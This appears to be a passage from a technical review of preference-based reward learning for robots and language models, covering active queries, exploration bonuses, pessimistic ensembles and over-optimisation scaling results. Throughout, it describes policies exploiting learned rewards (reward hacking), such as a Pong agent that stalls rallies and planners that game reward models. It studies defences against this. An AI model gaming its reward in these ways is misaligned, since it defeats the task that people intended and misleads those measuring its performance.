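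To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained each version on generated labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each video game. Choosing pairs at random sometimes worked better than choosing them by variance. They call their variance rule a crude approximation and suggest choosing pairs by the expected value of the answer instead. Another version used a single reward model, but this also meant choosing pairs at random, so it does not isolate the benefit of averaging several models.

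Collecting all the labels at the start worked poorly. The policy moved on to behaviour that the early clips did not contain, and the reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Even random questions about current behaviour can expose this kind of failure, which well-chosen questions about old behaviour may miss. Continuing to collect labels therefore seems more important for preventing exploitation than choosing the pairs of clips cleverly.

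Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated why the variance rule had given mixed results. Using a pole-balancing task and small grid worlds, Clarke tested seven possible explanations, including poor uncertainty estimates and asking too many questions at once. Two properties of the task mattered. One is how many labels a good reward model needs, since active queries can't reduce that number much if a few random ones are enough. The other is how often the agent produces especially informative behaviour, because an algorithm can only choose from the clips it has.

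### Questions about recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues tested active queries in the offline setting, where the questions must come from a fixed set of recordings. Their method, OPRL, starts with a few random comparisons, then repeatedly picks a pair, gets a label and refits the ensemble. In one simple maze, it came close to the performance of the true reward after 15 comparisons, ten of them chosen by disagreement, but 15 were not enough in a larger maze.

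They focused on five tasks in which uninformative rewards did badly. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Simulated runner | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
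| Kitchen robot arm | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |
| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 |

Shin and colleagues write that choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but their table shows the opposite for traffic merging. Random questions also did better on one of the 11 other datasets, the one with recordings of the simulated runner at two skill levels. When disagreement was measured with dropout instead of an ensemble, the average on the five tasks was 71.9, worse than with random questions.

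Each score averages only three training runs, too few to rank the two ensemble rules. When Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, the kitchen score for information gain fell from 158.8 to 102.8, while the score for disagreement rose from 105.0 to 138.5. The results also depend on the offline algorithm; with a different one, dropout did better than the ensemble.

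The benefit also depended on the number of starting comparisons. On the runner, disagreement had a larger advantage over random questions with 50 starting comparisons than with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few to train models whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active queries. Their explanation for 100 fits Clarke's finding about easily learned rewards. In the *OPRIDE* experiments on Meta-World robot arms, questions chosen by reward disagreement were no better than random ones.

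Active queries can still work well with unpromising data. In a small study, six people taught a simulated point to circle a maze anticlockwise using recordings of it moving between random places, although no recording contained a full circuit. Their comparisons also trained the point to reach a goal in the larger maze, where the disagreement method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

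A question is only useful if the person can answer it. Reward predictions may disagree widely on two failed attempts that are impossible to compare, for example if one drops the sponge and the other misses the plate. *SPEAR* (2026) trains simulated robot arms on comparisons made by vision-language models, which can decline to answer. It tests four strategies for choosing questions, using a simulated labeller that sometimes abstains or answers incorrectly. On drawer opening, random questions led to a final success rate of 14%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The best strategy considered both how informative a pair was and how likely the labeller was to answer.

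### Asking about the behaviour that scores highest

To catch exploitation, an algorithm can also request labels for behaviour with high predicted reward, even if the models agree. Policy training is most likely to exploit errors there, because the robot learns the behaviour that scores highest. An overestimate does little harm if the behaviour still scores poorly.

Suppose there are 100 worthless behaviours with a true value of 0 and one good behaviour with a true value of 2. The reward models all share the same errors, which vary randomly between behaviours with standard deviation 1. The models never disagree, so disagreement can't help choose what to label. If a person labels the behaviours in random order, finding the good one takes 51 labels on average. If they start with the highest predicted reward and work down, it takes about nine, because about eight worthless behaviours score higher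 than the good one on average. Along the way, the person corrects the eight or so worst overestimates.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this idea on physical robots in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. Their method, VICE-RAQ, starts with images of completed tasks and trains a success classifier to distinguish them from images the robot collects during practice. It occasionally picks the recent images that the classifier rates as most likely to show success and asks a person whether the task is complete in each one. The robots learned to arrange objects, place books on a shelf and drape cloth after one to four hours of practice.

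If the robot has found a cloth position that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, the person marks it as a failure and refitting lowers its score. If the robot has succeeded in a way that the original images did not show, the person's label stops the classifier from treating it as a failure. The classifier also treats unlabelled practice images as failures by default, which lowers the scores of frequently visited exploits even before anyone sees them.

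This only works if the person can recognise the failure in the image. If the camera cannot show whether the sponge touches the plate, asking the person about a high-scoring near miss may add another wrong label. The robot also has to reach the bad state before the person is asked about it, which could be too late if the exploit damages something.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) look for exploits before deployment. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour and uses it to synthesise new behaviour for a person to label. It searches for behaviour with high disagreement, high predicted reward, low predicted reward or high novelty. Policy training will later search for high predicted reward too, but here the resulting exploits appear in synthesised clips rather than on a robot. Searching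 for low predicted reward can reveal good behaviour that the reward model underrates, an error that pessimism would leave in place.

In tests with simulated users on two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game, ReQueST's reward models transferred better to new starting conditions than those of earlier methods, and ReQueST corrected exploitable rewards before the agent was deployed. This protection depends on the environment model, though. People will not label a movement that the model cannot generate, and they will spend time judging any generated movements that no robot could make.

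Random questions about current behaviour offer some of the same protection, because training makes an exploit more frequent. Once waving appears in 30% of recent clips, 51% of random pairs contain at least one clip with waving. Query by committee can skip all these pairs if the models' predictions about waving agree, so it may catch a shared error later than random choice would. Mixing in random or high-reward questions avoids relying entirely on disagreement to find errors. Active queries can also fail when a feature people don't care about always accompanies one they do.

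### Adding disagreement to the reward

All these methods need informative behaviour to ask about, and a policy that keeps doing what it already knows may not produce any. Some algorithms therefore give the robot a bonus for behaviour on which the reward models disagree. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call their version RUNE. It uses

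reward = μ + βσ

which is the usual pessimistic formula with the sign reversed. The coefficient β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every training step. Depending on the setting, it halves about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps.

The gentle wipe and the flick of the sponge both had a mean reward of 1.0, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 1.25. A pessimistic reward with λ = 1 scores them at 0.84 and −0.25. RUNE initially scores them at 1.01 and 1.06, so the robot tries the flick and people can label it. If they dislike it, refitting should lower both its mean reward and the disagreement about it, and the robot would go back to wiping.

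Liang and colleagues added this bonus to PEBBLE, a preference-based algorithm that already chose its questions by disagreement. They tested it on six Meta-World tasks with two label budgets per task, generating the labels from the true reward. The bonus raised the average success rate from 90% to 97% at the larger budget and from 82% to 95% at the smaller one, which was usually half as large. On door opening, the learned reward also ended up closer to the true reward, which suggests that the extra exploration produced more useful labels.

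Some of these gains reflect a difference in only one of five training runs. With 10,000 labels on a sweeping task, for example, success rose from 80% to 100%, and the spread between runs suggests that one run without the bonus failed completely. Liang and colleagues also tuned the rate at which β shrinks and reported the best result.

The bonus was small by design. Each reward model outputs a value between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three outputs cannot be much above 1.15, and the bonus cannot exceed about 0.06 per step. A larger coefficient or unbounded rewards would give the robot a much stronger incentive to seek disagreement for its own sake.

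### A bonus for drone acrobatics

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used a similar bonus to train a drone to fly repeated vertical loops. At each step, their method, REC, adds |X| to the ensemble's mean reward, where X is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation σ. The bonus is never negative and averages about 0.8σ.

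REC also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula. It treats the total reward of each clip as a normal distribution and calculates

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean rewards differ by 1 and each standard deviation is 0.5, the model gives a 92% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip. If each standard deviation is 2, it gives only 64%.

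Before each refit, REC tests every reward model on the new labels and restarts the worst one from random weights. The table shows the results as the researchers added these parts one by one, using 1,000 generated comparisons for each version.

| Training method | Simulated walker | Drone loops |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 930.7 | 432.4 |
| Ordinary preference learning | 719.0 | 238.9 |
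| With the new preference formula | 777.5 | 281.0 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 829.4 | 153.9 |
| With model restarts as well (REC) | 815.1 | 382.4 |

On the drone, REC reached 88% of the score of the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for ordinary preference learning. But adding the bonus without restarts cut the score by nearly half. Perhaps a badly fitted model increased disagreement in the wrong places and the bonus then drew the drone there. Merk and colleagues did not test restarts without the bonus, so the bonus may have contributed nothing to the final result. The results are also noisy, with three runs per method and a standard deviation of 174 for the worst version.

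REC's disagreement would make a poor warning signal because it partly reflects the training target and noise in the labels, not only missing data. The models otherwise tend to converge on identical predictions, so the researchers add a loss term that pulls average disagreement on the labelled clips towards 0.05. The new preference formula also lets the models fit contradictory labels by disagreeing more.

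A person also provided 1,000 comparisons for the loops and declined to judge another 64 pairs. Excluding ties, this person, who had designed the hand-written reward, agreed with it only 61% of the time. Policies trained on generated labels and on human labels both flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone, and a policy trained only on human labels flew a vertical figure of eight. All the exploration took place in a simulator, so unfamiliar manoeuvres could not break the drone during training.

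### Planning with several bonuses

Disagreement about the reward is only one reason to explore. UBP2, the method of Nabail and colleagues, also gives a bonus for uncertainty about what an action will do and about how valuable the final state is. It imagines short runs of H steps with a learned model of the dynamics and looks for actions that maximise

Σ γᵗ(μ_r + λ_r σ_r + λ_d σ_d) + γᴴ(μ_q + λ_q σ_q)

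The subscripts r, d and q stand for reward, dynamics and value. The robot takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The algorithm tunes the three coefficients during training.

UBP2 also favours questions about pairs with both high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty, and it ranks candidates from all stored behaviour instead of a small sample. The table gives results on ten Meta-World tasks, with labels generated from the true reward. Success is averaged over all of training, so methods that learn sooner score higher.

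| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| Without its way of choosing questions | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

Removing the reward bonus made almost no difference on average and raised success on door opening from 71% to 85%. Much more of the benefit came from exploring uncertain dynamics and from asking about promising behaviour. This supports using predicted reward to help choose questions, although the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the larger pool of candidates. The comparison with RUNE is weak evidence about the reward bonus, because even UBP2 without any optimism did slightly better than RUNE.

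### When an exploration bonus is sound

A bonus for disagreement makes sense if people will label the behaviour it encourages. Exploration then exposes unsupported scores, and people correct them before the robot has practised the behaviour for long. If the reward is frozen, nobody labels the new behaviour and the disagreement never shrinks. With RUNE's initial coefficient, the flick would keep its advantage of about 0.05 per step, or about 5 points of return at γ = 0.99, and training would make it more common because the models disagree about it.

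UBP2 stops planning with bonuses when the label budget runs out and switches to a learned policy. RUNE reduces its bonus on a fixed schedule, whether or not labels are still arriving. In its tests with fewer labels, the simulated human labeler stopped answering partway through training, yet success remained high. The small, shrinking bonus evidently did no harm on those tasks, but a larger or permanent one might.

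Labels must also be able to resolve the disagreement. If people are evenly divided about splashing, and each reward model learns from a different sample of their answers, the models may keep disagreeing for a long time. A policy that earns a bonus for disagreement would then splash more without producing much useful information. Nabail and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty separately for the reward.

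Exploration also requires that failed trials do little damage. A drone can crash thousands of times in a simulator, but a real robot trying unfamiliar behaviour might press a plate until it breaks, and labelling that behaviour afterwards does not undo the damage. Engineers can restrict exploration to speeds and forces that are safe whatever the reward models predict, or use a simulator and show people the results. Neither RUNE nor UBP2 was tested on a physical robot.

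### Optimistic questions and a pessimistic policy

An algorithm can explore through its questions and still be cautious about what the robot does. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Sim-OPRL. It learns a model of the dynamics from recordings, generates simulated behaviour, and asks people to compare the results. After the last question, it chooses the policy that maximises

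estimated reward − reward uncertainty − dynamics uncertainty

The questions focus on behaviour that might still be best. Suppose the labels allow these ranges of reward for three ways of cleaning a plate.

| Behaviour | Estimate | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wiping | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Edge-scrubbing | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Jabbing | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.3 |

Jabbing has the widest range, so a rule based only on uncertainty would select it for the next question. The answer would not help to choose a policy, because even the best plausible value for jabbing is below the worst for slow wiping. An optimistic rule would instead select slow wiping and edge-scrubbing for people to compare. If the robot had to start work now, a pessimistic rule would choose slow wiping. If further labels narrowed the range for edge-scrubbing to between 0.8 and 1.0, the same rule would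 switch to edge-scrubbing.

The main drawback of pessimism is that it rejects good behaviour along with bad when neither has labels. Optimistic questions help by getting labels for the unfamiliar behaviour most worth considering, without the robot having to try it first. However, the people answering have to judge simulated behaviour, which may be unrealistic where there are few recordings.

Pace and colleagues also analyse the simpler approach of asking only about recorded behaviour, as OPRL does. Their bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one has two parts:

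shortfall ≤ dynamics term + α × (constant / √number of comparisons)

The constant depends on coverage and on how complicated the reward can be. Asking four times as many questions halves the second part of the bound but leaves the first unchanged, since preferences don't show how actions change the world. The factor α is 1 for random questions and at most 1 for questions chosen by uncertainty. Under this bound, active queries can help but aren't guaranteed to, which fits the mixed experimental results.

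The guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the class of functions the algorithm can learn, and the final penalty still misses any error that all the plausible rewards share. The optimistic questions may reveal such an error, but only if the overrated behaviour remains among the candidates the algorithm shows to people and they can see what is wrong with it.

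## How much over-optimisation pessimism prevents

Offline experiments are a poor measure of how well pessimism prevents exploitation, because a policy that stays close to good recordings can perform well even when trained on a wrong reward. A better test is to optimise the learned reward harder and harder while tracking the true reward. Researchers have done this carefully with language models, and pessimistic ensembles prevented most over-optimisation. In the closest equivalent with simulated robots, the ensembles clearly helped in only one of five settings.

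### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a true reward that training never uses directly. Researchers increase the optimisation pressure, for example by training for longer or choosing from more candidate behaviours, and plot the true reward at each stage. A single measurement at the end can mislead, because a policy whose true reward rose to 80 and then fell to 60 gets the same final score as one that learned slowly and has only reached 60.

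The test also needs two baselines. Training on a single reward model shows how severe over-optimisation is without a safeguard. Training on the plain average of the ensemble shows how much the penalty adds. Averaging reduces overestimates by itself, so comparing one model only with five penalised ones would mix the effect of averaging with that of the penalty.

Researchers have to compare the methods at equal performance or at equal distance from the starting policy, because a strong enough penalty prevents exploitation by preventing learning. A robot arm that stays at rest beside the plate doesn't exploit the reward by waving the sponge, but it doesn't learn to wash the plate either. Counting specific failures also helps because, as Luo and colleagues point out, one kind of failure can become more common while the success rate rises.

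### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Checking the reward model on comparisons it has not seen would be much easier, but its average error can be low even when it misjudges behaviour that is rare in the test data. Suppose waving makes up one in 1,000 recorded steps, the model overrates each of those steps by 1 point, and every other score is exactly right. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that waves at every step collects 100 points of false return at γ = 0.99.

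A low error does guarantee a good policy under strict conditions. Suppose there are finitely many combinations of state and action, each makes up at least a fraction d of the test data, and the average absolute error is ε. No single error can exceed ε/d, because a larger one would push the average above ε by itself. The policy that maximises the learned reward then falls short of the best policy by at most

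2ε / (d(1 − γ))

If d is one in 1,000 and γ is 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 point requires an average error of at most 0.000005. For any fixed error above zero, the guarantee becomes useless if some behaviour is rare enough. On a real robot, most possible behaviour never appears in the test data.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found that a learned reward can be accurate on held-out comparisons but unreliable on the movements a planner considers. Their simulated robots plan by scoring 256 candidate movements with a learned reward and favouring the highest-scoring ones. One reward model for opening a drawer got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. With a model trained on camera images, which got 87% right, the robot opened the drawer in one of ten runs when the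 planner searched hard.

The most accurate model gave the worst planning results. It was trained on 300 comparisons by a person and got 97% of held-out comparisons right, yet the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs under hard search. The person could not choose between the two options in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, still ordered by true return, it never opened. Planning evidently depended on the order of the close pairs, which accuracy on the clear pairs does not measure.

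Held-out accuracy can help an engineer choose between training methods. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns how strongly people prefer an option as well as which one they prefer, generally improved the accuracy of reward models on four simulated control tasks, and the policies trained on those models also improved. However, held-out accuracy does not show how hard a robot can safely optimise a reward model.

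### The over-optimisation curve in language models

The most controlled measurements come from language models and are several years old. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of these for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the scores the large model gave its answers.

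They applied the pressure in two ways. *Best-of-n selection* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, so a larger n means more pressure. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method moves from the starting policy, they used the *KL divergence*, the average of log(probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy) over the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward followed

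best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n = 60,000.

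Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the start but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

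Reinforcement learning also covered much more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. It is therefore fair to compare reward models at equal distance under one algorithm, but not to compare two algorithms that way.

The basic finding has held up with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a true reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explains 97% to 99% of the variation in true performance.

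### Pessimistic ensembles in language models

Coste and colleagues repeated this set-up with ensembles of five reward models. They trained the models on the same 46,000 pairs of answers, varying only the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They compared a single reward model with the ensemble's plain average, its minimum, and its mean minus a variance penalty. The single-model result is an average over the five members, so it does not depend on which one was chosen.

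In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with noisy ones. These figures cover all three ensemble methods together, so averaging may account for much of the gain. Pessimism had one clear advantage with noisy labels, where the true reward eventually fell when answers were selected by the plain average, but not when they were selected by the minimum or the variance penalty.

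Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The researchers used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps. Both pessimistic rewards reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small closeness penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped the decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which greatly reduced performance.

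The combination seems to work because the variance penalty largely keeps the policy from drifting towards answers on which the models disagree. With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance grew about 2.5-fold while the policy trained on the plain average, but only about 20% with the penalty.

Ensembles of four or five models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Most reasonable penalty weights worked. The main best-of-n results use λ = 0.5, and the variance measurements above use 0.1. These weights multiply a variance, so they don't transfer directly to a penalty on the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty exceeds one standard deviation only when the standard deviation is above 2. The penalty's relative size also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

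This is strong evidence that pessimism can work, but the conditions were favourable because random label flips do not consistently favour one kind of answer. A person who misreads a camera angle may make the same mistake many times. Eisenstein and colleagues used different tasks and reward models, and found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

Pessimism can also make results more reliable without improving the average. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) simulated a choice among 1,000 options whose estimated rewards had independent errors, some much larger than others. One method limited all changes to the policy equally, and the other limited them more where the estimates were less reliable. Both earned an average reward of about 4.64, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.13 with the first method and 0.04 with the second. When the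 errors were more similar in size, the standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.12. This benefit matters for a robot that has to work the first time, but a test that reports only average performance would not show it.

### When pessimism rejects the right answer

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested pessimistic rewards with much less reliable judges. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, each with eight judges. Each judge gave a reward of 1 if the answer matches its own target and 0 otherwise. Six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct target, depending on the experiment. Using the minimum of the judges' rewards, or their mean minus one standard deviation, was less robust to the judges' errors than an alternative called ROSA.

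A short calculation suggests why. If even one judge has the wrong target, the correct answer gets a minimum score of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the minimum provides no training signal. The mean minus the standard deviation is about 0.3 for an answer that six of the eight judges accept, −0.1 for one that three accept, and −0.2 for one that a single judge accepts. An answer that all eight reject scores 0, so with only three correct judges, this reward ranks an answer that nobody accepts above the correct one.

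ROSA considers several possible reward functions instead of assuming the worst case. It samples several answers, takes the highest reward among them under each reward function, and averages these rewards. Suppose there are two reward functions, each giving 1 to a different answer and 0 to the other, and the policy gets two attempts. A policy that always gives the first answer scores 0.5. One that picks each answer half the time scores 0.75, because each answer has a 75% chance of appearing at least once.

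The varied policy suits tasks where someone can choose among several attempts. With only one attempt, it satisfies each judge half the time and has no advantage on average. A robot handling a fragile plate usually gets one attempt. The comparison is still a warning for robotics, because it shows that pessimism works only when the reward models mostly agree on good behaviour.

### Discounting uncertain rewards in a grid world

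*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports much larger effects in simple control tasks. Its method, UARD, divides an action's estimated value by a factor that grows with uncertainty:

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimate from five value networks, σ_m is their disagreement, and σ_h is the spread of three simulated annotators' ratings. In the experiments, λ is 2 and both α and β are 0.5, so an action with a value of 8 and a total uncertainty of 1 scores 4. The formula is pessimistic only for positive values. An action with a value of −8 and the same uncertainty scores −4, so the uncertainty raises its score.

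The main tests use grids in which reaching a goal earns a reward of 10, each step subtracts 0.1, and "trap" cells add 4 although the true objective penalises entering them. On the smallest grid, an ordinary agent ended up visiting the trap about 16 times per episode, compared with nearly zero for UARD. Discounting by the value networks' disagreement alone left about four visits, and discounting by annotator spread alone left nine. On the largest grid, UARD reduced visits by 93.6%.

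These annotators make the problem unusually easy. The standard deviation of one annotator's noise is 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the spread of the ratings marks the cells the agent should avoid. Real annotators, however, may agree confidently that an exploit looks good. The value networks learn from the same reward, and their disagreement about the trap shrank as the agent gained experience, while the annotators' spread stayed high.

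UARD seems to reduce task performance substantially. On the biggest grid, average training reward fell from 166 to 1.2 per episode. The study attributes the fall to avoiding the traps, but UARD still visited them 2.7 times per episode, which should earn about 11 points. Step penalties can't exceed 8 points, so an agent that also reached the goal would average at least 13. UARD's agent therefore seems to have rarely reached it. On the smallest grid, its true return of −4.0 is exactly the penalty for 40 steps without reaching the goal. That is hard to reconcile with its training return there of 9.1, which is roughly what an agent would earn by going straight to the goal.

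Tests on a simulated hopper and walker give less direct evidence. On the walker, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while UARD stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movement. The study treats the higher returns as exploitation, but a robot that had learned less would also stay near 110. In sensitivity tests, agents occasionally exploited the reward with λ below 2 and explored too little with λ above 10. Training takes two to three times as much computation as with a single network.

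### Planning against a learned robot reward

No published robot study seems to plot how the true reward changes during reinforcement learning with a single reward model, a plain ensemble average and a penalised ensemble. Hu and colleagues compared PDS with an equally large ensemble, but only on final scores after offline training. Bakshi and Bose come closest, although their robots plan with the learned reward instead of training a policy on it.

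Their planner starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour. At each step, it creates 256 noisy versions of the next 20 actions this policy would choose. It scores each version with the learned reward, averages the versions with weights proportional to exp(score / T), and carries out the first action of the average. The *temperature* T controls the optimisation pressure, which is weak at T = 3 and so strong at T = 0.01 that nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring version. In the main tests, the planner predicts the outcome of each version with the true simulator, so that prediction errors are not mistaken for errors in the learned reward.

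The table gives the true return. The runner and hopper use 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, and the other columns use the number shown.

| Method | Runner | Hopper | Drawer, 500 generated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy without planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weight on all plans | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
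| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Hard search, one reward model | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, mean − standard deviation of five | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The disagreement penalty clearly helped only on the drawer task with generated labels, where it raised the return from 504 to 801 and opened the drawer in all ten runs, compared with 11 of 20 without it. The other four differences are small enough to be due to chance. The return of 801 is still below the 852 from weighting every plan equally, which requires no reward model.

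Averaging also explains part of that improvement. Hard search on the same five models without a penalty scored 611. It apparently used the models' average, in which case averaging accounts for about a third of the gain on the drawer and the penalty for the rest.

Bakshi and Bose suggest that the robots exploit the reward in two ways. With generated labels, the planner lifts the arm into a part of the workspace that the recordings never reached. The models disagree there, so the penalty works. With human labels, and when sliding a plate, the planner seems to choose plans that score well at one moment but no longer do so when it replans at the next. The models tend to agree on those scores, so the penalty has little effect. Across their experiments, disagreement understated the spread of the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

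Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than the penalty. When the researchers used half of the 500 drawer labels for this, a single reward model scored 834 and the penalised ensemble scored 975, which is better than the copied policy.

### Limiting the search

Another response to an unreliable reward is to search less. Bakshi and Bose derive how much true improvement a planner can guarantee when it knows only the standard deviation σ of the reward model's errors across the N candidate plans:

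guaranteed gain = estimated gain − σs, with s = √( Σ (wᵢ − 1)² / N )

Here wᵢ is the weight on plan i relative to equal weighting, so s is 0 when all plans count equally, 1 when the planner spreads its weight evenly over the better-scoring half, and about 16 when it picks the highest-scoring plan of 256.

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The better half scores 0.8 above average, so its true gain is at least 0.3. The top plan scores about 2.8 above average, but the worst-case correction is 8, so its true value could be as much as 5.2 below average. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search is guaranteed to produce an improvement.

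The calibrated search in the table estimates σ from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the reward model orders a fraction c of them correctly, its estimated correlation with the true return is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. At c = 0.75, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 71% of the spread. At c = 0.5, the planner stops searching, as it did for the drawer with human labels. The method succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, but it stayed below the copied policy on both, and it gave up some of the improvement on a window-opening task where harder search was safe.

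Those results rely on ranking the 100 pairs by true return, which nobody can do on a real robot. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked the pairs instead, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. It opened in all ten when another person ranked them.

### What should carry over to robots

The over-optimisation curve should have a similar shape across tasks. In each of Bakshi and Bose's tasks, the change in true return at distance d roughly follows ad − bd², the same form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n selection. But the safe amount of optimisation varies. True return peaked at a distance of 1.2 for the runner and 1.0 for the hopper, fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, and kept rising on the window-opening task. An engineer therefore has to find the peak separately for each task and reward model.

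Best-of-n selection, in which a robot samples several actions and performs the one a learned model scores highest, carries the same risk. With a model trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 or more actions gave worse results on the drawer and plate tasks than performing a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single action however many candidates there were.

The gains in Coste and colleagues' experiments are a poor guide to how much pessimism would help robots. Their reward models learned from 46,000 comparisons and scored complete answers, while the simulated robots had 300 to 2,000 comparisons and each action changed the situation for the planner's next choice. Staying close to known behaviour was also not enough to prevent over-optimisation, since all the planner's candidates were noisy copies of a competent policy's actions. Reinforcement learning on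 a frozen reward can move much further from its starting policy than this planner can, so it may exploit the same reward models more severely.

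## Why reward models in an ensemble make the same mistakes

A disagreement penalty lowers a reward only where the models differ, so an error they all share still affects training. Shared errors are likely because the models usually learn from the same camera images and the same labels, given by the same people, and often start from the same pretrained network.

### Common and individual errors

For any behaviour, the reward from model k can be written as

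R_k = r + c + e_k

where r is the true reward, c is the error common to all the models, and e_k is model k's individual error. The ensemble's mean is r + c + ē, where ē is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting this mean from R_k leaves e_k − ē. The common error cancels, so disagreement measures only the individual errors.

Suppose a gentle wipe has a true reward of 1, and five models score it at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Waving the sponge has a true reward of 0, but all five models overrate it by about 2, at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The standard deviation is 0.16 for both behaviours, so a penalty lowers both scores by the same amount for any λ, and waving stays 1 point ahead. Taking the minimum also leaves it 1 point ahead. Both methods assume that the models disagree where the overestimate is large, which is false here.

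Adding models shrinks ē but does nothing to c. If the common and individual errors are independent of each other, the error of the mean has variance

Var(c) + Var(e) / K

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this split between shared and individual error to analyse how far a search can exploit an ensemble that scores text. If each model's error has variance 1, the shared part has variance ρ, the correlation between any two models' errors, and the mean error of K models has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

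In the earlier example with 100 worthless behaviours, a single model overestimated the behaviour it scored highest by 2.5 on average. The table gives the expected overestimate for ensembles with different error correlations.

| Correlation between errors | One model | Five models | Twenty models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
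| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

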